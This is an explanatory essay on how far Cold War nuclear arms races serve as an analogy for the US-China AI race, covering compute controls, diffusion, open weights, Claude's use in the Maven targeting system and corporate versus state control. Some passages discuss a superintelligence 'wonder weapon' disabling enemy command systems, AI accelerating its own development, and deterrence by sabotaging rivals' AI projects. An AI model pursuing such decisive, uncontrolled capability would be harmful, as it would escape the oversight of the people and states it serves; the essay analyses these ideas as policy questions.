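# Where Cold War weapons races fail as analogies for AI development races

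## What were the Cold War weapons races, and why is AI development compared with them?

In the Cold War weapons races, the United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear arms between the 1940s and the 1980s, each responding to what the other had or might soon have. By the end, the two countries owned tens of thousands of warheads and could hit each other's cities in about half an hour. Politicians, company heads and scholars now often compare the competition to build more capable artificial intelligence to those races. Some of them want their own government to speed up, and others want everyone to slow down.

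A strategic weapon is one meant to strike an enemy's homeland or its long-range forces, which in practice means nuclear warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. An arms race is the competitive building of weapons by rivals, each responding to what it believes the other has or will have, so a country can race against a rival that is not building more weapons. A technology race is competition to lead in a technology, whatever people use it for. The competitors may want profit or prestige, and the race may never produce a weapon. The AI race, meaning competition among companies and states to be first to more capable AI, is a technology race, but whether it is also an arms race is disputed.

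### The weapons races, 1945 to 1986

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| First test of a two-stage hydrogen device | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| First long-range flight of an intercontinental missile | November 1958 | August 1957 |
| First satellite | January 1958 | October 1957 (Sputnik) |
| Largest warhead stockpile | about 31,000, in 1967 | about 40,000, in 1986 (estimate) |

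In a paper printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace illustrates the change that atomic weapons brought by comparing the number of bombers in two American attacks on Japan. In March 1945, the United States sent more than 300 bombers to burn Tokyo and killed more than 100,000 people. In August, a single bomber destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb. For four years, only the United States could carry out such an attack.

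The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, and within months President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off fusion and has no practical upper limit on its power. The device the United States tested in 1952 released roughly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was the size of a small building and no aircraft could lift it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. The United States exploded a far more compact device in March 1954, and in November 1955 a Soviet bomber dropped a true two-stage weapon, in which a fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate fusion stage.

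The two sides also competed over how to deliver their warheads. Bombers took hours and could be shot down, while an intercontinental ballistic missile took about half an hour and nobody had a defence against it. The Soviet Union flew one first, but Americans paid more attention to Sputnik, the satellite that the same type of rocket put into orbit in October 1957. A rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead to Chicago. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency and put new federal money into science teaching. Missiles in hardened silos and submarines followed in the 1960s and eventually gave both sides a second-strike capability, meaning forces able to survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return.

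American and Soviet warhead counts tracked each other less closely than the phrase "arms race" suggests. The United States held about 300 warheads in 1950 and about 18,600 in 1960. The Soviet stockpile, which outsiders can only estimate, was still under 2,000 in 1960. It peaked nineteen years after the American one, which had by then fallen by about a quarter. Historians still disagree about how much of the buildup was a response to the rival and how much was a response to pressure from air forces, navies, design bureaus and contractors at home. Calling AI development "another arms race" therefore compares it to a buildup whose causes are still disputed.

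### What AI developers are building

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust automatically during training. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

A training run is the computation that produces a model, which is saved as a file. Thousands of chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the model's parameters a little at a time to improve its predictions. This can take months and usually happens in a private data centre.

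Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model, measured in operations or chips. Of the inputs to AI, it most resembles a nuclear material. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, compare advanced chips to enriched uranium and plutonium because all are finite physical inputs that the end product requires. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute. Panda thinks the comparison has serious limits. Physics largely determines in advance how much enriched uranium is a worrying quantity, but nobody can name the equivalent number of chips, because data, training methods and model design also matter.

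Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers usually distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches humans across those tasks. Politicians sometimes use the term more broadly. After a summit in September 2026, the White House said that the United States and China had agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred label, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). An official statement that uses the term may therefore be about ordinary software.

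### Who makes the comparison, and for what

People have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have won out. In Washington, the favourite version is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. The commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, and in the same sentence as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second definition is much more demanding and comes close to superintelligence.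 The specific requests were more modest than the program's name suggests. The commission asked for authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, the top priority in the American system for defence orders, for items the project would need. When asked in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) what the project would consist of, commissioner Michael Kuiken said it had to be "contract vehicles with AI companies".

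Speaking in February 2025 at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called for a "Manhattan Project 2". OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman stood beside him, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* quotes Wright as saying it was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race". That November, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order that promises an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for science that connects federal datasets to its national laboratories' supercomputers, and to apply AI to at least twenty problems in fields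 such as fusion, critical materials and biotechnology.

These proposals keep the urgency and public money of the 1940s but not the arrangement in which the government owned the product and was its only customer. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 made the same complaint, that the Manhattan Project image hides the fact that the American government is not the main builder of AI systems. They also noted that the Manhattan Project cost under $50 billion, while investment in AI data centres has passed $400 billion.

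The Manhattan Project was not part of the Cold War. Its planners feared a German bomb, which Germany never came close to having, and the contest with the Soviet Union began about when the project ended. The analogy therefore combines two different races. The one Wright uses had a winner, while in the Cold War race the United States' monopoly on the bomb lasted four years.

Sputnik is the other common comparison. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries talked about DeepSeek. They describe a loop in which officials invoke a race to justify spending and restrictions,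 then cite those measures as proof of the race. They conclude that the race is not a fact that the commentary merely describes. That goes too far, because an arms race depends on what each side believes about the other, and talk that changes those beliefs can start or speed up a real race. Their loop does give a good reason to distrust the word "race" when it comes from someone seeking funding.

Company heads use the nuclear comparison to argue both for denying technology to rivals and for restraint. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likened selling advanced Nvidia chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). In June Anthropic published a warning about AI that improves itself and urged its rivals to help build a multilateral regime of AI arms control, in the paraphrase of the Council on Foreign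 Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The two positions are consistent enough, since American governments tried to keep the bomb from their enemies in the same decades that they negotiated limits on it with the Soviet Union. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an AI counterpart to the agency that regulates American nuclear power plants, as Klyman and Piliero note, and United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres proposed one to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Eric Schmidt, once the head of Google, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and the researcher Dan Hendrycks instead proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would threaten to sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. The Daily Caller News Foundation's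 *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* covered the launch.

Others use the same history to argue against any agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) cites Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control as a reason to refuse AI arms control with China. It argues that Beijing favours a treaty because it intends to cheat while American companies obey. Anthropic and the institute both reason from Cold War arms control but reach opposite policies. The analogy cannot settle their disagreement, which depends on details such as what inspectors could count under nuclear treaties and whether anyone can count the equivalent in AI.

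### What scholars take from the nuclear case

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, using pairs of terms such as "arms control" and "artificial intelligence", and then followed up the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War arms races. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or only sought to extend existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

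These filters suit her purpose, but they bias the sample, because a scholar who thinks the comparison is hopeless has little reason to write an article drawing lessons from it. The fact that the 43 mostly find the comparison useful is therefore weak evidence that it is useful.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. The first group studies the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. Toby Ord, for example, looks at how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that nobody should put off AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, expecting secrecy to give them time, because rivals would be close behind. The second group, which includes MAIM, deals with international security. Most of these scholars accept the label "arms race" for military applications of AI but reject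 it for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses across the economy. Some build hybrids instead, such as Stafford and colleagues, who combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. They found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous and that spending on safety can raise total risk by encouraging earlier deployment.

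A third group designs international institutions and agreements. The IAEA is the model it uses most often and also the one it criticises most often, since inspectors can weigh uranium but not software. The last group studies domestic safety regulation and is the most optimistic of the four. It draws its lessons largely from the licensing and insurance of nuclear power plants and from other risky industries such as aviation, so it has little to say about the weapons races. "The nuclear analogy" is therefore several analogies, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

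These writers name much the same differences. AI is software rather than a physical object like a warhead, and it progresses faster. Private industry leads its development, whereas states controlled the bomb from early on. AI is also much harder to monitor, and the world has not agreed on its dangers as it did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite this list, because authors use it in three ways that do not require the two cases to be closely alike. First, it provides vocabulary: nuclear strategists spent decades working out what deterrence and stability mean, and their terms help people say exactly how the AI case differs. Second, it can serve as a warning when a scholar uses the differences to show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Third, it helps people imagine new policies. In the 1940s serious people proposed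 handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, and that precedent makes it easier to discuss equally bold ideas now.

She is right about all three points, but they support less than the politicians want. Having a vocabulary for deterrence does not show that anyone can deter an AI project. The bold precedent shows only that officials once discussed an idea, which then failed.

### When a lesson carries over

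Wright uses the comparison as evidence in his sentence about winning the race. He implies that the country that got the bomb first gained a decisive advantage, so the country that wins the AI race will too. General similarities or differences between AI and the bomb can't settle whether this argument is right. A historical lesson carries over only if the conditions that made it true are also present for AI. Testing this means identifying what happened, the mechanism that caused it, and the conditions the mechanism depended on, then checking whether each condition holds for AI.

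Hatz's review describes one failed and one successful attempt to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have taken control of dangerous nuclear activity everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it. In 1968 both countries signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which most countries have since joined. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose account Hatz summarises, attribute the plan's failure to Soviet suspicion that it would cement American dominance. They attribute the treaty's success to the fact that by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both had come to see stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as in their interest.

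One lesson from the nuclear race is that a rival will reject a plan that locks in the leader's advantage. This depends on there being a leader, a rival with some hope of catching up, and nobody able to compel the rival to sign. All three conditions hold for the United States and China in AI, so the lesson applies. Another lesson is that hostile great powers can agree to keep a dangerous technology from spreading. This depends on mutual vulnerability and a shared idea of what stability would look like. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers have such an idea for AI, so this lesson can't yet be applied. Because two lessons from the same technology and the same two governments can differ in whether they apply to AI, "is AI like nuclear weapons?" is too broad a question to be useful.

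When a condition is missing, the Cold War case no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason. Export controls on chips might be wise even if a chip is nothing like a warhead. The conditions can also be uncertain, since there has been only one nuclear age and, as Panda points out, specialists still disagree about basic matters such as how deterrence works and whether states can control escalation. Where they disagree, each explanation has to be tested separately. If fear of retaliation kept the superpowers from war, a peaceful AI race needs something that serves the same purpose, but if they avoided war by luck, there is no mechanism to copy.

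## What difference does it make that AI is a general-purpose commercial technology?

A nuclear warhead has one use, and its owners hope never to use it. An essay on AI and deterrence from the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the main purpose of the American military had been to win wars and from then on must be to avert them. A warhead earns nothing and costs money to guard and maintain, whereas a frontier model brings in revenue from the day its developer starts selling it. More than a billion people use AI, and a single model may be writing one customer's software while translating another's contract.

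The value of a general-purpose technology such as AI depends on how widely people adopt it. Electricity is the usual example. Colin Kahl, the head of policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, compared AI to electricity in the podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) and said AI would be "laced into all the things".

### Who is ahead, and in what

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", calls on the United States to win in AI as it won the space race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson object that the space race had an obvious end, a flag on the Moon, and that competition in AI has none. Rivals copy each advance and the contest goes on. To win for good, a country would have to stop its rival from ever catching up, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research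 or frightening it into permanent submission.

The race to the Moon had a finish line, but the missile race, like AI development, did not. The United States won nothing when its warhead stockpile peaked. But planners could count and compare the two sides' launchers, and in the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could even say roughly how much was enough: the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The counts were a poor guide to how a war would go, but they gave the two governments something to argue about and later to limit.

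Nobody has an equivalent unit for AI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre distinguish at least five contests between the United States and China. The countries compete to build the best models, to bring AI into their national security agencies, to spread it through their economies and to shape the technology the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which Kahl thinks both should avoid. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts three contests in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), so analysts disagree on how many races there are.

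A country can lead in one area of AI and trail in another. In late 2025, Kahl estimated that the best Chinese models were perhaps six months behind the best American ones and Chinese chips years behind, but thought that in almost every other area the contest was much closer or China was ahead. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Kahl predicts that American companies may keep the lead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into factories and machines.

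Estimates differ even for compute, the easiest of these things to count. In November 2025 Kahl estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 15. Two months later the figures were roughly 70 and 10. The first estimate covered machines in the United States or run elsewhere by American cloud companies, and the second covered what each country's firms controlled. Both methods are reasonable, but neither measures how much a country benefits from its chips.

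### What restraint gives up

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap 2,692 missiles. This took away nothing that the public used. The missiles had provided at most security, and the two governments had decided that they could be just as secure without them.

A limit on AI can mean giving up much more than a limit on missiles did. Companies lose income, and their investors lose the return on the data centres they have paid for. Patients and scientists may wait longer for drugs and discoveries that better models would have helped to find. There is also more to gain from cheating. A government that broke a limit on AI would get any military benefit, as it would from breaking a missile treaty, but its companies could also take customers from those that kept to the limit.

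The commercial cost of restricting AI depends on what is restricted. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would cost businesses nothing. Under a cap on the size of the next training run, developers could still sell every existing model and would lose only the improvements from a larger run, whose value nobody knows beforehand. A cap on chips would be the most expensive, because developers use the same chips to train new models and to serve customers. Missile negotiators had much less need to distinguish restrictions by their commercial cost, since intercontinental missiles had few civilian uses apart from launching satellites.

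Commerce also gives governments leverage over AI that they never had over warheads. A company with customers has a reputation to lose, and people it harms can sue it. Arbel and Tokson point out that every advanced economy already weighs the benefits of technological leadership against the harm done by drugs, coal plants and cars. They complain that talk of a race exempts AI from this weighing by making any rule look like surrender. They favour safety standards and a measured pace at the frontier, which would give up some speed but keep most of the income.

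### Why adoption may matter more than invention

The atomic bomb did not have to be widely adopted to have an effect. Three weeks after the first test, the bombing of Hiroshima showed the world what had changed. By contrast, the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but most American factories did not run on electric motors until the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

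In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding builds a theory of great-power competition on this delay. He argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology fastest pulls ahead, whoever invented it, whereas the usual account holds that a country rises by inventing first and dominating the new industry that results. In Ding's account, the gains come late and from many industries at once, each of which has to work out its own uses. They therefore depend more on the supply of ordinary engineers and the links between laboratories and firms than on the number of brilliant inventors.

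The late nineteenth century is Ding's best case. Germany dominated the new chemical industry, especially synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the most productive economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, and the colleges that trained large numbers of competent mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding attributes Japan's failure to do so to American firms using computers across more of the economy.

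If this is right, a lead of some months at the frontier matters less than Washington's language implies. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) accordingly recommends preparing for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI. Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) argues that Beijing already thinks this way, and favours systems that are cheap and easy to export over having the single most powerful model. Even so, Chorzempa doubts that China is as far ahead in using AI as many people assume.

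Ding's theory explains shifts in economic power over decades, so it can't be used to predict who would win a war three years from now. It is also based on technologies that spread slowly, while AI reached its first billion users within about four years of ChatGPT's release. Using a chatbot requires much less change than reorganising a factory, so the slow part of adoption may still lie ahead. But an AI system that can do much of the reorganising itself, as electric motors could not, would shorten that part.

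Adoption also makes the contest less zero-sum, because a good Chinese model can be useful to an American firm, while a Soviet warhead could only make Americans less safe. Kahl worries that Chinese models would spread the Communist Party's values abroad. That is a real concern, but it is about influence rather than attack.

### How models and methods spread

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The developer can't then take the model back or see who uses it, and users can remove its safeguards. Publishing the parameters also makes the model hard to charge for. Osaji writes that China has therefore tried to lower the cost of building such models, beginning with central control over where data centres go.

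Competitors also learn from developers who keep their parameters secret. Arbel and Tokson describe several ways that knowledge spreads. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly. Competitors can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to its models, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges.

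Sometimes a competitor needs only to see that something works to follow a leader. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and said little about how it worked. Rivals could see from the release that the approach was worth funding. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up often pulls its competitors along, and so may not widen its lead at all.

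Hiroshima also showed physicists that a bomb could be built, and Soviet spies had the plans of the American plutonium design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. The Soviet Union still needed four years, largely because it had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. DeepSeek already had a strong model and a stock of chips when o1 appeared, so its four months don't show how long a newcomer would take. Still, secrets leaked in both cases, and in the 1940s the lack of fissile material held the follower back.

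Leads that rest on manufacturing can last much longer. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips, because these depend on enormous investment and on skills that nobody can write down. Kahl estimates a gap of months in models and years in chips, which fits this pattern.

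### Can anyone keep AI scarce?

Nuclear non-proliferation works by controlling the material. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University describe it as an export cartel whose members supply countries that want nuclear energy and refuse those that want bombs. A cartel has power only while outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no ingredient a cartel could withhold in this way.

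Advanced chips are the obvious part of AI to try to control, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. But Horowitz and Kahn argue that smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, that Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. If a free model a few months behind the best is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, then controlling the best chips does not control most uses of AI.

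They add that a bomb's value depends on whether a country has one at all, since even a crude weapon from the 1950s would still deter an attacker and change how other countries treat its owner. This is why the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This makes being second more bearable, but it also means that nobody reaches a point where they can stop, since few people would pay for a language model from 2022.

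Horowitz and Kahn would rather work through bodies that already set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Their case against non-proliferation is strongest for existing models. It is weaker for the frontier, because controls can be useful even when some countries get past them. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite nuclear controls, but people still count the system a success because it delayed others and kept the number of nuclear states to nine. Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that export controls slow rivals down. If the goal is to delay a rival's largest training runs, chip controls look more like the nuclear regime than Horowitz and Kahn's title suggests.

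Defenders of the comparison can also point out that governments have regulated a technology with good and bad uses before. Nuclear reactors make electricity and medical isotopes, and the non-proliferation treaty promised its members access to civilian nuclear energy in return for giving up the bomb. But civilian and military uses of uranium are physically easier to tell apart. Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons normally use about 90 per cent, so an inspector can measure how close a country's uranium is to weapons grade. Even that distinction was imperfect, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI may not allow a similar distinction, because the same model file could plan a delivery route or an air raid.

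### Claude in the Iran war

The clearest case so far is Claude, the model Anthropic sells to the public. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video for targets. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the resulting platform combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map, marks possible targets, ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit them, and lets an officer order the strike.

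Palantir's commercial customers can choose among several companies' language models on its platform. But Maven runs on classified networks, where Anthropic was the first frontier developer to offer its models, so Maven used Claude. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, rank them by importance, and draw up new lists from damage reports within minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. According to CSIS, the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven.

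One missile hit a primary school in Minab on the first day and killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that American maps still showed the building as part of a base, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the likely cause. Nobody has shown that Claude contributed. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what part it had played (Stan 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*), whereas the firms that built Minuteman missiles knew what their product was doing.

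An Iran-linked group also tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to a disclosure by Anthropic that CBS News reported in September in *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. The same product was therefore on sale to civilians, in use inside the American targeting system and in the hands of people hunting American ships, which could not have happened so quietly with warheads.

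Anthropic tried to limit military use of Claude. It refused a contract that would have allowed "any lawful use" and wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Replacing Claude inside Maven takes work, but a general-purpose model has substitutes, so one seller's refusal does not deprive the military of the capability.

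### A military race inside the wider one

None of this rules out an arms race in military AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "speed wins" in military AI, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people want. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If China builds its own version of Maven in response, that fits the definition of an arms race. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also calls the wider contest a race, and sees one race among a handful of companies and another between the superpowers.

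A race in targeting software differs from one in missiles because the essential component comes from the civilian market and improves whether or not any army pays for it. Targeting software also hasn't had an effect like Hiroshima's. Nine months into the war, Iran was still striking American forces in the region, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

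Superintelligence could give the AI race a finish line. Horowitz and Kahn grant that it might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, and the Modern War Institute's essay considers a "wonder weapon" able to get past an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems. The leader would have to gain and use such a capability before rivals a few months behind gained it too. Whether it could do so depends on how sharply AI can speed up its own development. Arbel and Tokson also note that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to any network and would be hard to disrupt with a cyberattack, so a country that reached superintelligence first could still face China's existing missiles.

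## How does a race between companies differ from a race between governments?

During the Cold War, the government on each side paid for nuclear weapons, guarded the designs, decided whether to use the weapons and could cancel them. In AI, investors and customers supply most of the money, companies own the models, and chief executives decide when to release them. Governments can intervene at every step, but so far they have done so irregularly.

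### Who pays and who owns the result

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time. The US Army ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves and hid the spending in its budget, so only a few members of Congress knew what they were voting for. Private firms did much of the work, but only as contractors. DuPont built the plutonium-producing reactors for a profit of one dollar and gave up any patents.

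The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made government ownership of the American nuclear programme permanent. It gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material and nearly every plant able to produce it, and it banned patents on atomic weapons. No American company could own a power reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. The Soviet Union had no private industry, and two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the bomb programme under a committee led by Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, who could draw on prison labour.

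Dubach's *Two Anthropics* traces the funding and revenue of one AI company. Anthropic raised $124 million in an early funding round in 2021 and $3.5 billion in a single round in early 2025. By February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion. Within three years its revenue had grown from nothing to an annual pace of about $10 billion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as returns to shareholders. In Dubach's account, though, its safety strategy also depends on selling, because a company that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier or companies that care less will set the standard there.

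Because AI companies are funded by investors and sales, a legislature can't end the race by refusing to pay for it. Congress could have cut the nuclear weapons budget in any year, but it doesn't vote on Anthropic's budget. Investors could withdraw their money, and probably would if sales collapsed, but they would be responding to falling profits rather than to danger.

### Who keeps the secrets

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of atomic weapons or the production of fissile material was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if no official had seen it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Soviet weapons designers lived in closed towns that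 did not appear on maps. Iskander Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute describes scientists in both countries as working in "monastic, state-imposed isolation".

AI companies protect their methods with contracts, passwords and their own security staff. Employees can resign and join a competitor, and California, where most of the leading American companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic. Another OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, lost his job there in 2024 and soon published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that likened Silicon Valley's work to the race for the atomic bomb. Investors then backed his hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) reports that the fund had grown to $45 billion when it collapsed in July 2026, after the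 Chinese company Moonshot AI released a cheap and very capable model. Aschenbrenner published forecasts rather than technical instructions, but most of what Bethe's article contained was already public too.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that AI has not yet reached the nuclear race's level of secrecy and technology control. Rehman warns that this leaves important research on corporate networks outside secure government sites, where foreign spies and saboteurs can reach it more easily. Rehman also warns that the American government may not know what its own companies have built. That would be a serious handicap in arms control talks, where Cold War negotiators relied on detailed knowledge of their own arsenals.

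### Who decides to use it

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express authority. American presidents have had sole authority over nuclear use ever since. An aide follows the president with the "football", a briefcase used to order a launch, and the president carries the "biscuit", a card used to prove his or her identity.

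Gibbons compares this power with that of chief executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She notes that a missile kills within half an hour, whereas a model does harm later, when other people use it to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure, for example. She finds the comparison useful because it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, according to polls. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree.

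Gibbons is right about the concentration of power, but the two kinds of decision differ in ways that matter for controlling them. No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, while a chief executive may release several models a year as ordinary business, and no single release need look important. Voters can remove a president, but a chief executive answers to a board, which can have less power than it appears to. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. However, a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, which is impossible with a launched missile.

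Some investors worry more about companies refusing to let the government use AI. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz imagines that a private company called McBombalds had built the atomic bomb. Its Oppenheimer tells the government that the board is uncomfortable with bombing Japanese cities and will grant only conditional access. The story makes a private veto look absurd, but McBombalds was the only supplier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to other companies. The story would fit AI better if one company were so far ahead that the government had no substitute.

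### Why a treaty would not bind a company

A Cold War president could stop a weapons programme by giving an order. In October 1958 President Eisenhower halted American nuclear tests. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, had argued against a halt, but the laboratories could not test without the government. The pause lasted almost three years. Treaties worked the same way. When the United States agreed in 1987 to give up its medium-range missiles, it stopped buying them, and the manufacturers had no other customers.

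A treaty binds only the states that join it, so if Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit training runs, OpenAI would not be a party to the agreement. In American law, a treaty that requires changes to domestic rules usually has no force against private firms until Congress passes a statute. The ban on chemical weapons shows that this can work. Chemical companies make substances that can also go into weapons, so Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring them to report on those substances and admit international inspectors. The industry's main trade association supported the treaty, which made this easier. A limit on AI would need similar legislation, and companies that disliked it would have a second chance to weaken it after the negotiations ended.

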